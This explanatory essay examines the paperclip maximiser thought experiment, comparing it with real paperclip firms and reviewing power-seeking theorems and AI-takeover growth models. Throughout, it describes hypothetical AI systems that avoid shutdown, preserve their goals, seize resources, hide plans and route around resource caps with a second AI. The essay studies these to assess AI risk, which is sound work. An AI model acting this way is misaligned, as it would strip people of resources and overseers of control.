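# The paperclip maximiser and the question of whether AI production would stay tied to human demand

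## The thought experiment and the economic ideas behind it

A paperclip maximiser is an imagined artificial intelligence (AI) whose only final goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and pursues instrumental goals, such as getting money or electricity, only because they help with a final goal. A machine pursues a goal by choosing whichever action it predicts will bring the goal closer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, published the example in 2003, and it has become a standard illustration of how an AI could do vast damage while pursuing a goal that sounds harmless.

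Read literally, the paperclip maximiser is also a story about production. The AI keeps making more of a good that people want only in modest numbers. Economists can state fairly exactly why an ordinary factory would stop, but it is an open question how many of those reasons would still apply if AI systems ran the factories.

### Bostrom's story

The paperclip maximiser takes up two sentences of *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). Bostrom defined superintelligence as any intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He worried that people would assume such an intellect had a human character, when human motives are a poor guide to what it might pursue. People seldom make willing slaves, he noted, but a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its highest goal and feel no urge to rebel. It could also have a "completely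 arbitrary" goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist every attempt to change that goal.

The other sentence comes in a discussion of what could go wrong. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system and creates a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It starts to turn "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip manufacturing facilities". Bostrom did not describe how people die, and nobody in his version owns a factory or orders any paperclips.

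Bostrom did supply parts of the mechanism elsewhere in the paper. He expected a superintelligence to develop molecular manufacturing (assembling products molecule by molecule) and self-copying space probes, and he thought the first superintelligence might well have no rival able to stop it. He also explained why it would keep its goal. An agent judges its options by its current goals, so an agent that wants X will decline to turn itself into one that wants Y, because it will see that the change would lead to less X. Bostrom limited this argument to agents with one clearly identified top goal, and he doubted that humans have one.

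The programmers in the thought experiment mean well, and the AI has no malice toward humans. *Paperclip maximizer*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's encyclopedia entry for AI safety researchers, repeats a line that many people now associate with the example, that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms it can use for something else. The journalist Angela Chen (2014) reported in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* that Bostrom devised the example as a contrast to the science-fiction plot in which a hostile organisation programs software to conquer the world. He was concerned about a powerful, wholly nonhuman agent without common sense.

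Bostrom used the paperclip example to show how much depends on the goal that designers give a superintelligence. He did not want it to stop the research. He argued that a superintelligence with good goals could reduce other dangers, such as wars fought with advanced nanotechnology, and concluded that building one with great care and as soon as possible seemed to carry the lowest overall risk.

LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry written by members of an online forum on reasoning and AI, explains that the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and the product carries no emotional charge. In a story about an AI that wins wars, readers might be unsure whether the trouble lay in the war or in the AI. Paperclips are harmless, so the trouble must come from the AI's single-minded pursuit of them. The entry also applies the argument to goals that people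 care about. An AI whose only aim was to eliminate cancer could do so by vaporising everyone who might get it. An AI that maximised smiles, as a stand-in for happiness, could rearrange human faces. Smiles here are a proxy objective, which is a measurable target used in place of what people really want that leaves part of it out.

Two general claims lie behind the story, both usually stated as Bostrom (2012) put them in *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and the thesis concerns which agents are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals, such as staying in operation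 and keeping their present final goal, because these help with nearly any aim. Philosophers have argued for and against both theses.

### What the AI counts, and where its goal comes from

People who retell the story often change it without noticing, and some of the changes matter for the economics.

One difference concerns what the AI counts. In Bostrom's 2003 paper the goal is to manufacture paperclips. In his 2012 paper it is to maximise the total number of paperclips in the AI's "future lightcone", the part of space and time that its actions could ever affect. Yudkowsky is more exact. His maximiser adds up, over all paperclips and the whole lifetime of the universe, the number of seconds that each one lasts. If clip *i* lasts *T*ᵢ seconds, the AI's score is

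*U* = *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + …

and it always takes the action that it expects to give the highest score. One clip that survives for two years is worth as much to it as two clips that survive for one year each. The entry in LessWrong Wiki has yet another version, in which the AI maximises the number of paperclips "in its collection". The entry credits this version to Bostrom's 2003 paper, where no collection appears.

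An AI that counts all existing paperclips gains nothing by taking a box of them from somebody's desk, but an AI that counts only its own collection gains by buying or stealing the box. In Chen's version, the AI collects, buys and steals clips before making them on a planetary scale. An AI that counts every clip it manufactures could raise its total by melting down old clips and making new ones. All these versions end with the AI using every resource it can get, but they differ in how much property and trade would matter to it along the way.

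The versions also differ in where the goal comes from. In popular retellings, somebody tells the AI to make paperclips and it carries out the instruction too thoroughly. Bostrom's version is similar, but the programmers make a design mistake, so nobody need have asked for paperclips. On a further reading, the goal is a by-product of training. People try to give the AI a different goal, and its internal processes settle on one that looks random to humans. According to the LessWrong entry, Yudkowsky has since said that this was the lesson he first intended, and the example was renamed a "squiggle maximizer" to make it clearer. The entry also credits him with the first mention of the idea, on a mailing list, though it's not clear that this settles who thought of it first.

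All three origins are forms of misalignment, a difference between the goals an AI system pursues and those its makers or users intended. If somebody ordered paperclips, production began with a real human want and went on after it was met. But no human want lies behind a goal that arose by accident in training, and a more carefully worded order would not have prevented it.

### How a real paperclip firm decides when to stop

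Paperclips are also useful for an economic discussion because a government agency has studied the industry for thirty years. The United States has charged an antidumping duty (a duty on goods that exporters sell at less than fair value) on paperclips from China since 1994, and every few years the United States International Trade Commission, or USITC, reviews whether American producers still need it. According to its 2017 review, an American producer buys steel wire, draws it to the right thickness on high-speed machines and winds it onto spools. A rotary device then bends the wire around wedges, and the firm cuts and packs the finished clips.

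ACCO Brands, the best known of these firms, was one of only two American producers left by 2021. Large discount retailers dominate its main market, and clips differ little between makers, so price matters a great deal. In the early 1990s, cheap Chinese clips stopped American producers from raising their prices in line with the cost of wire, and ACCO cut prices and moved towards thinner clips to keep its customers. After the duty took effect, at rates from 46 to 127 per cent, imports from China fell from 4.9 billion clips in 1993 to 164 million in 1998.

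Demand later fell as well. American consumption was 2.5 per cent lower in 2016 than in 2014. By the time of USITC's 2023 review, the two producers had told it that offices and homes were using less and less paper and that the pandemic had made matters worse. Production, shipments and net sales were all lower in 2021 than in the earlier years the commission had examined. The commission keeps the quantities confidential, so the size of this drop is not public.

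Falling demand may not explain all of it. The American producers' share of the market was also smaller than in 2016, though larger than in the earlier years examined, so imports had taken some sales. The producers also had an interest in looking vulnerable, since they wanted the duty to stay. Still, when ACCO moved paperclip production from Wisconsin to Mississippi in 2019, it staffed and equipped the new plant for current demand. It told the commission that it could restore its earlier capacity if there was demand.

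A paperclip maximiser would never leave that capacity unused. To see why ACCO does, let *q* be the number of clips it makes, *p*(*q*) the price at which buyers will take that many, and *c*(*q*) the cost of making them. Its profit is

profit = *p*(*q*) × *q* − *c*(*q*).

A firm gains from making another box of clips only if the box adds more to revenue than to cost. When offices print less, they will buy the same number of clips only at a lower price. The last few boxes then bring in less than their wire costs, so the firm makes fewer. It also makes fewer when wire becomes more expensive, as it did before the 2023 review. The maximiser's score is the number of clips and doesn't include price. It has a reason to save wire and energy only because whatever it uses for one clip can't be used for another.

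None of this requires ACCO's managers to care about people who need to hold papers together. The firm's output is tied to buyers because the firm is trying to make money, and buyers pay only for things they have some use for. That use can be a strange one. In an earlier review, the commission concluded that large buyers were likely to order Chinese clips along with other office supplies partly because the clips could bring a shipping container up to its weight limit.

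The connection is also limited by people's ability to pay. Economists infer people's consumption preferences, meaning what they want to use or enjoy, from what they are willing to pay, which depends on having money as well as on wanting the thing. Someone who wants a box of paperclips but has no money adds nothing to demand, so a profit-seeking firm has no reason to serve them.

### Consumption, investment and final demand

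So far "buyers" has covered several kinds of spending that economists keep apart. Consumption is the use of goods and services by people to meet their own wants. A student who buys clips for her essays is consuming them. Intermediate goods are goods that a producer uses up in making other goods or services for sale. ACCO's wire is an intermediate good, and so are the clips that a law firm buys for its files, because the law firm sells legal services. Investment is output that adds machines, buildings or computers instead of meeting anyone's wants directly, such as a new wire-bending machine. (The trade commission's own term, "apparent consumption", is much looser: it covers what American producers ship to the home market plus imports, whoever the buyer may be.)

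Final demand is spending on goods that no producer uses up in making other goods for sale. In the national accounts of a country it is the sum

final demand = *C* + *I* + *G* + *X*,

where *C* is household consumption, *I* is investment, *G* is government spending on goods and services and *X* is exports. Statisticians leave out intermediate goods to avoid counting the wire twice, once as wire and again inside the clip.

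The word "final" can be misleading, because a wire-bending machine counts as final demand even though nobody wants one for its own sake. Ordinarily, ACCO buys the machine because it expects retailers to order clips, and the retailers order clips because they expect somebody to use them. But the accounting definition does not require that anybody eventually use what the machine makes, so a machine that made only more machines would also count as final demand.

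In Bostrom's paper, "paperclip manufacturing facilities" spread over the Earth, and national accounts count building factories as investment. They also count additions to unsold stock as investment in inventories, which would include the finished clips. Statisticians value such stock at market prices, however, and the price of the trillionth paperclip would presumably be close to nothing, so the hoard might add very little to measured investment. The factories and machines could add more if anybody were still buying and selling them. Because investment is part of final demand, an economy could in principle record high final demand while human consumption shrank to zero. This follows from the definitions alone and is not evidence that it will happen.

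### Three cases that are easy to confuse

Suppose ACCO hands its Mississippi plant to an AI and tells it to earn as much as it can for the shareholders. The AI will make what its owners can sell. If offices use less paper, it will make fewer clips, as ACCO's managers would, because unsold clips would reduce profit. If it is smarter than the managers, it will probably notice the drop in demand sooner. People could still have plenty to complain about, including who gets the profits, but the plant won't make far more paperclips than people want.

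A true maximiser is an AI that wants the output itself and values money only as a means to it. According to LessWrong Wiki, a maximiser of roughly human intelligence might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them, or start to manufacture them. During that period it could look like any other business, selling something that people want and spending the proceeds on wire. An observer might not be able to tell it from an AI that works for shareholders until one more clip would no longer pay for itself. At that point the shareholders' AI would stop, while the maximiser would continue for as long as it could get wire.

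In the remaining case, AI systems run most firms in an economy, and each pursues an ordinary business target such as sales or growth rather than maximising something as simple as paperclips. The firms sell more and more to one another. For example, a mine supplies a steelworks, which supplies a maker of mining robots, which supplies the mine. A growing share of what the firms make might then serve nobody. In the extreme form, called a production web, automated firms trade mainly with one another and no longer serve human needs.

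Bostrom's example doesn't extend to a whole economy, and he more or less said so. He excluded corporations from his definition of superintelligence because they are not integrated enough to count as intellects, and an economy is less integrated than a corporation. His argument about an agent that protects its top goal therefore doesn't automatically apply to a large group of firms that share no top goal. Whether such an economy would keep making things for people depends a good deal on who owns the firms and who has money to spend, so inspecting each machine's goals separately would not be enough to find out.

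## Why a maximiser would take resources it was never given

In Bostrom's 2003 story, the AI goes from wanting paperclips to converting the Earth in a single sentence, although nobody has given it the Earth. The argument for why it would do this is short, but it needs more premises than most retellings mention. For the paperclip case they are:

1. The AI has an open-ended final goal. However many paperclips exist, it would rather there were one more.
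2. It can plan. It predicts what each course of action would lead to and takes the one that it expects to yield the most clips.
3. More resources always help. Extra metal, energy, machines or computing power would let it make more clips or protect the ones it has.
4. Humans hold some of those resources, or could interfere, for example by switching the AI off.
5. It gives no weight to human interests, except where they affect the number of clips.

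Because its goal is open-ended (1) and resources are useful for pursuing it (3), the AI always has a use for more resources. ACCO has no use for a second plant in Mississippi if offices won't buy the clips, but a maximiser does. Because it can plan (2), it will compare ways of getting more, such as buying wire, borrowing money or seizing a steelworks, and choose whichever leads to the most clips after allowing for the risk of failure. Humans affect this choice because they own the steelworks and might switch the AI off (4). The AI would gain from having what they have and from making sure that they can't stop it. Most people would refuse to poison a town for profit even if they were certain of getting away with it, but an AI that gives no weight to human interests (5) has no such reason to refuse.

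These premises give the AI a motive to take resources but leave open whether it would succeed. If humans are strong enough to punish theft, buying the wire may produce more clips than stealing it. So the AI takes what it was never given whenever it expects that to produce more clips than trading or leaving people alone.

Bostrom made the same argument for other goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow quotes a passage from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) about an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of π. Bostrom wrote that in many situations this AI would have reason to acquire "an unlimited amount of physical resources" and, if possible, to eliminate potential threats. Gallow notes that Bostrom hedged most of these claims and never set out the argument in full.

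### How much would it have to care about people?

An agent can find resources useful without being willing to do whatever it takes to get them. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful, but he isn't going to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He therefore distinguishes three claims: that power is useful for most goals, that most intelligent agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. An argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, and he concludes that neither the leading informal argument for it nor the leading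 mathematical one establishes it.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to this point and compare AIs with nation-states. A state that seeks power doesn't always destroy all its competitors, since it may give at least some weight to the welfare of the people who live in them. On this view, a little concern for humans might be enough to keep a power-seeking AI from destroying them.

For a maximiser, though, a little concern might not be enough. Suppose that the AI's score is

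*U* = *N* + *w* × *H*,

where *N* is the number of paperclips, *H* is 1 if humanity keeps control of its future and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the weight that the AI gives to this, measured in clips. It will disempower humanity whenever doing so yields more than *w* extra clips. Let *w* be a trillion, which is about two hundred years of American imports of Chinese paperclips at the 1993 rate. That sounds like a great deal of concern, but an AI that could turn a planet into clips would pass a trillion early on. Thorstad calls this sort of misalignment "rapid swamping". The agent does care about people, but it can achieve so much of something else that its concern for them is outweighed. The result depends on the open-ended goal as much as on the low weight. If additional clips mattered less and less to the AI, so that their total value could never pass some ceiling, a modest weight on human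 interests could be enough to protect people.

The orthogonality thesis supports only the claim that indifferent agents are possible. A forum essay, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, criticises people for defending this modest claim and then reasoning as if they had shown that such agents are likely. How likely they are depends on how developers train AI systems and is partly an empirical question.

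### An AI that wants only a million paperclips

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that replacing an endless goal with a limited one, such as making one million paperclips and no more, might not help.

Suppose the AI's score is 1 if at least a million paperclips exist and 0 if they don't. Its expected score is then the probability that a million exist. It makes a million and counts them, but the counter may have jammed, or some of the clips may be too badly bent to qualify, so the AI is only 99.9 per cent sure that it has succeeded. It could build a better counting machine and check every clip again to find and make up any shortfall. If this raises the probability to 99.99 per cent, the expected score rises by 0.0009, from 0.999 to 0.9999.

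A human customer would consider the second count a waste of money. The AI's score doesn't account for money or anything else the count uses up, so any gain is better than none. The next round of checking might add 0.00009 and the one after that 0.000009, but the gains never reach zero, because a careful reasoner never becomes completely certain of a fact about the world. The AI could therefore have all the paperclips it wants and still keep using metal, energy and computers to become more certain that it has them. It might make very few unwanted paperclips but an enormous amount of inspection equipment.

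The limit does change how much risk the AI will run. If it is already 99.9 per cent sure that it has met its goal, it can raise that probability by at most 0.001. Suppose it considers seizing a power station to run its inspections, and angry humans will melt down all the clips if it fails. The attempt is worth making only if the chance of failure is below one in a thousand. An AI with an open-ended goal might accept a far larger chance of losing everything, because it has far more to gain. So a limited goal offers real protection while people can fight back, but much less against an AI that could take what it wanted with almost no risk.

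### Caps, "good enough" and deadlines

Designers could stop the endless checking by making effort count against the AI. If they subtract 0.001 from the score for each hour of machine time, a recount that takes an hour and gains 0.0009 is no longer worthwhile, and the AI stops at 99.9 per cent. This removes the premise that more resources always help. The designers could also set a fixed limit on wire and electricity. An AI that wanted to be sure it had stayed within the limit would not have the same reason to keep checking, since checking would use up the electricity it was trying to save.

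Effort is hard to measure. A cap on the electricity used by the AI's own machines does not cover a second AI that the first one sets up elsewhere, or people it persuades to do the checking for free. The cap is a proxy objective for something like "don't have a large effect on the world", and a capable planner would look for large effects that the cap does not cover.

The designers could instead tell the AI to accept any plan with at least a 99 per cent chance of producing a million clips. Economists call this satisficing. It changes the second premise, because the AI no longer looks for the best plan and has no reason to go on once it has made and counted its million. But the rule still allows extreme plans. Running an ordinary factory for a few days would qualify, and so would seizing every factory in the country or building a true maximiser to do the job. Much then depends on how the AI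 chooses among acceptable plans. If it picks the most ordinary plan or the one that uses the fewest resources, the people nearby are probably safe, but mostly because of how it chooses rather than because it satisfices.

A time limit makes resources less useful, because they take time to gather. Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would be irrational for this AI to hoard resources or improve its own mind, because that would delay the delivery. A deadline is a weaker restriction than urgency. An AI that wants as many clips as possible by Friday still has an open-ended goal until Friday, and if it could seize the steelworks by Wednesday, it would have a reason to do so. Combining a deadline with a fixed number restricts the AI more. If the goal is for a million clips to exist at noon on Friday, then after noon nothing the AI does can affect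 whether it succeeded, so it has no reason to recount or to resist being switched off. But an AI of this kind is useless for projects that run past the deadline, and these may be the ones its owners most want done.

### Would most goals lead an AI to seek power?

So far the AI's goal has been known. But if a goal arose by accident in training, the AI's designers might not know what it was, and would want to know how agents with unknown goals tend to behave. Bostrom claimed that such agents would mostly pursue the same things, including resources, which he called instrumental convergence. Several researchers have tried to express this claim mathematically, usually by asking whether most possible goals would give an agent reason to gain power.

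*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a standard model from machine learning, the Markov decision process. In this model, the world has a finite number of states, and an agent moves between them by choosing actions. Each state has a reward, and these rewards represent the agent's goal. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible, with later rewards counting for less according to a discount rate *γ* between 0 and 1. When *γ* is near 0, rewards beyond the next step count for almost nothing, and when it is near 1, rewards in the distant future count almost as much as present ones.

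They defined the power of a state *s* as

power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where *V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward it gets for being there already, and the average runs over many possible assignments of reward. The factor in front keeps the figure from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1. Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that somebody has shut down stays in one state for ever and gets whatever reward that state happens to carry, which is 1/2 on average, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can either remain where it is or move to one other state and remain there will take the better of the two. The larger of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average, so its power is 2/3.

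The main results compare all the ways of assigning a goal's rewards to different states. If going right gives the agent a copy of every option it would have by going left, then at least as many assignments favour going right as favour going left. A related result covers shutdown for agents that maximise average reward over the very long run. Suppose such an agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is being switched off. If four different rewards are assigned to these states at random, being switched off gets the highest reward one time in four, so three quarters of the assignments give the agent a reason to avoid it. The same holds in Pac-Man, where death leads to a single final state and survival to thousands of others. Most goals, even those unrelated to the game's score, give the agent a reason to avoid the ghosts.

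These results apply to optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, and they require the options to match in the right way. The tendency can also vanish if the agent is short-sighted enough. In the researchers' small example, when *γ* is 0 and all rewards come from the same distribution, going left is as likely to be best as going right. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that agents gather resources at other agents' expense when *γ* is close to 1. They wrote that they did not yet formally understand whether or when power-seeking disempowers others.

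Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the agent need not be optimal, since a similar tendency appears in a wide range of decision procedures that can be aimed at different outcomes by changing a setting. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the prediction to learned policies, but only insofar as they optimise the reward used to train them.

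Thorstad mainly objects to counting states. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour going there. One could then make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland, which seems too easy. Alternatively, one could say that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly. But in that case the number of states was never a good guide to what agents would do, and shutdown might be no less attractive than a large number of similar states.

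He also doubts that we can learn anything about real agents by reshuffling their goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would turn him into a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of reshufflings that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They noted that their "most" counts every reshuffling equally, while designers usually try to specify a good goal, but added that it might be hard to find one that avoids the problem. The theorems don't explain how training selects goals.

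None of this touches an AI that, by stipulation, wants paperclips. It would avoid Dreamland because nobody makes paperclips there.

### Gallow's random desires and Tarsney's random utilities

Gallow uses decision theory to address the question, imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, who always chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Her desires assign a random value to each way the world could turn out. These values have the same average, are equally likely to fall above or below it, and are independent of one another. In any single choice between two acts, however elaborate, Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. For example, if she can either seize the power grid or go on calculating π, she is equally likely to prefer each.

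With three or more acts to choose from, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance, at least if the random values follow a bell curve. The value of an act with many possible results is an average over those results, so it tends to fall in the middle, while an act with one sure result is more often the best option and more often the worst. In one of Gallow's examples, the chances of her choosing the three acts are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

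When Sia has to make a series of choices, she is also biased towards those that leave her more choices later. Suppose each day she can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are ten prizes, each equally likely to be her favourite, she has a reason to pass up the first one nine times out of ten. In many simple cases, a similar calculation biases her towards keeping her present desires, as Bostrom predicted.

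Gallow found no general bias towards survival, better technology, cognitive enhancement or acquiring resources. Having more choices later can even conflict with survival. In one of his cases, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she lives, face the same choice again. If she sticks to her plans, she is much more likely to play. He concludes that the biases he did find give at best weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome.

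Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, used similar tools and reached a more favourable verdict. His agent also maximises expected utility, with utilities drawn at random in a way that treats all outcomes alike, rules none out and excludes complete indifference. In his simplest sense, an agent gains power if it can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could before, and some others. A random agent is more likely to choose an option that gives it more power than one that gives it less. If the additional power widens its possibilities in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept some risk or loss to do so. Survival usually counts as more power, because a living agent can roughly imitate a dead one by doing nothing. Money, energy and computing power may count too, though Tarsney admits that this takes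 more idealisation.

Real choices rarely fit this pattern, because most options close off something that another leaves open. Tarsney tried looser definitions of power, with weaker results, and then proved that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will choose. In a ten-outcome version of the choice his proof uses, the agent can either eliminate one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise one outcome to a 25 per cent chance and leave the other nine at about 8 per cent each. An agent that is happy with anything except one disaster does better by eliminating the disaster, which gives an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that values only one outcome does better by boosting it, which gives 1/4 instead of 1/9. No ranking of the two options by power predicts both choices. Even an agent with easily satisfied goals, which finds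 most outcomes nearly perfect, still wants enough power to prevent the few bad ones.

The prediction gets stronger as an agent comes closer to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Tarsney argues that nearly any maximiser would want absolute power unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt had serious downsides. His results support a much weaker prediction in a world with many powerful actors, where the attempt is dangerous and nobody can get close to absolute power. He also leaves open when one agent's power comes at the expense of another's. It need not, since friends ordering a pizza each have absolute power over the toppings if each would go along with anything the others suggested.

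Gallow and Tarsney disagree partly because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney's definition requires that an agent can reach the same outcome by different routes, so that one option can include everything another offers. In Gallow's main results, the outcome includes the route. A world in which Sia gets her prize after killing somebody differs from one in which she gets it peacefully, and she may care about the difference, so no option includes everything another offers. Tarsney accepts that his more certain predictions no longer follow if agents have preferences about their own actions, but he suspects that the general tendency would remain, since a random agent is as likely to be drawn to power as to dislike it.

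A paperclip maximiser belongs on Tarsney's side of this, because it values two histories with the same number of clips equally, whatever happened to people. But it is very different from Gallow's random agent, Sia. If you learn that a maximiser values a world with a billion paperclips, you know that it values a world with two billion even more, but you can't infer Sia's opinion of one world from her opinion of another. Almost none of her possible desires are for more of some simple thing. If training tends to produce goals with a simple pattern, Gallow's even odds could be a poor guide to those goals. The odds could be wrong in either direction, since the pattern might be concern for people.

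Sharadin raises another objection in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that Bostrom's claim needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. He considers two, one on which an act promotes a goal by making success more probable and one based on how well the act fits the goal, and denies that either supports the dangerous conclusion. This matters in the million-clip example because the AI keeps going only if raising the probability of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent counts as a reason to act.

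### Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept for the sake of argument that both premises of the standard case may be true, but argue that the conclusion doesn't follow because the premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The first premise is that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control. They think this requires general intelligence, which would include the ability to step back from a task and consider whether it is worth doing. The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They argue that this is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a goal that the agent doesn't question. Their forum summary, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, reconstructs the argument from the same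 two premises.

The objection applies well to the paperclip maximiser, which is supposed to be clever enough to outwit every government on Earth yet never concludes that making paperclips is a silly goal.

The natural reply is that outwitting governments takes only instrumental intelligence. The AI has to predict people's behaviour, design machines, hide its plans and persuade people to help. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction and planning, which covers all of these. The AI may even be able to think about its goal and understand every argument against valuing paperclips. It could write a good essay on the subject if that would get it more material for paperclips. But the arguments wouldn't move it, because it would still judge any new goal by its present one.

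This last step depends on the AI keeping its goal, and philosophers disagree about how far rationality requires that. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an AI could give up its paperclip goal without a mistake in reasoning. That would not make this likely, since giving up the goal would normally mean fewer clips. There are exceptions, such as an AI that could get a great many clips by agreeing to want something else.

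The reply seems to me too quick only if an agent that thought hard enough about what is worth wanting would come to want it through reflection alone. Some philosophers believe this about human beings, but nobody has shown whether it holds for machines. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that an AI with purely instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

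## Growth models in which the AI values a good that people do not

The arguments about power-seeking do not settle whether an AI would ever control the world's resources. Economists can describe what might happen if one did with an existing model in which a single decision-maker controls everything an economy produces and chooses how much to use now and how much to invest. They usually call this decision-maker a benevolent social planner and use the model to work out what would be best for people. The same mathematics describes the economy of a paperclip maximiser if the planner wants paperclips instead.

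### Swapping the good in the planner's problem

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, made this change. (AI researchers use "p(doom)" as slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster.) They begin with a planner who cares about human consumption and solves this problem:

maximise ∫ *e*^(−*ρt*) *u*(*C*(*t*)) *dt*, subject to *dK*/*dt* = *Y* − *C* − *δK*.

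*C*(*t*) is what people consume at time *t*, and *u*(*C*) is how much good it does them. The discount rate *ρ* makes later consumption count for less. The integral adds up the discounted good from now into the indefinite future. *K* is capital, meaning machines, robots and computers, *Y* is output, and *δ* is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. Under the constraint, capital grows by whatever output people don't consume, minus wear. So the planner decides only how much of today's output to give up at each moment in order to have more later.

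In an economy that needs human workers, adding machines brings in less and less, because there are only so many people to work with them. Growiec and Prettner assume that AI can do all the mental work, leave human physical labour out of the model, and assume that energy doesn't run short. An economy with twice as many robots and computers then produces about twice as much, so output is proportional to capital. (Whether such an economy could keep growing without human buyers is a separate question.)

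For the paperclip maximiser, they replace *C* with another good, *C*†:

maximise ∫ *e*^(−*ρt*) *u*(*C*†(*t*)) *dt*, subject to *dK*/*dt* = *Y* − *C*† − *δK*.

*C*† can be anything that the AI values and that doesn't keep people alive. The paper's "cartoon" example is paperclips. The other symbols mean what they did before. People get nothing and die, so the probability that humanity is still alive, *M*(*t*), is zero from the start.

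The model assumes this outcome rather than deriving it. It defines time zero as the moment when the AI takes over, so the AI controls all output from the start. It also leaves human consumption out of both parts of the problem, so that consumption is zero whatever the AI decides. Growiec and Prettner argue that a takeover is likely, because competition would push firms to hand decisions to AI and because an AI would seek resources for almost any goal. But they make that case in words, and the equations don't test it or show how the AI came to hold resources that now belong to people.

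### Food and paperclips on the same growth path

Growiec and Prettner try out growth rates for the AI's economy of between 5 and 40 per cent a year, partly because computing power has historically grown by 20 to 30 per cent a year. They don't calculate the rate, and write that their framework is unsuitable for computing optimal growth rates. But the two problems above are easy to solve using made-up numbers.

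Suppose that each unit of capital produces 0.35 units of output a year, that 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, and that the discount rate is 2 per cent. Let *u* be the natural logarithm, so that every doubling of the good adds the same amount to the score. If the AI makes one unit less of the good and invests it, it earns 35 per cent a year minus 5 per cent for wear. It has to set this 30 per cent against its 2 per cent preference for having things sooner. It therefore keeps putting off some of its enjoyment, but the more plentiful the good will be later, the less an extra unit will add then. With logarithmic utility, these forces balance when the good grows at

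0.35 − 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.28,

or 28 per cent a year. Capital has to grow at the same rate. With 100 units of capital, the AI produces 35 units of output in a year. It uses 5 to replace worn-out machines and 28 to build new ones, which leaves 2 for the good it values. So it reinvests about 94 per cent of output and spends about 6 per cent on the thing it is all for. The economy doubles roughly every two and a half years.

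None of this depends on what the good is. If it's food, people have 2 units to eat in the first year and about 33 a year a decade later. If it's paperclips, the same figures could come from an economy in which everybody is dead. A statistician with only the figures for output, investment and growth could not tell the two economies apart without finding out what was in the 6 per cent and who was using it.

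The two paths match exactly because the paperclip AI in the model has the same *u* and *ρ* as the human planner. The usual values for these come from studies of people, and there is no particular reason to expect a machine to share them. Economists often use a number *θ* to describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value. It is 1 for the logarithm and larger when the value falls faster. In this example, the growth rate is 0.28 divided by *θ*. When *θ* is 1.5, as in Growiec and Prettner's baseline case, growth drops to about 19 per cent a year, and the valued good makes up about 32 per cent of output instead of 6.

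Bostrom's maximiser values the trillionth paperclip as much as the first, so its *θ* is zero. Enough capital to make one paperclip today could make 1.3 next year, which are worth about 1.27 of today's clips after discounting, so the AI waits. It faces the same choice every year. If its economy can grow without limit, it builds factories forever and never makes a paperclip, and the problem has no best solution. In a finite universe, it would eventually run short of materials and start making paperclips. But it would make none for a long time, so its goal would be very hard to guess from what it produced.

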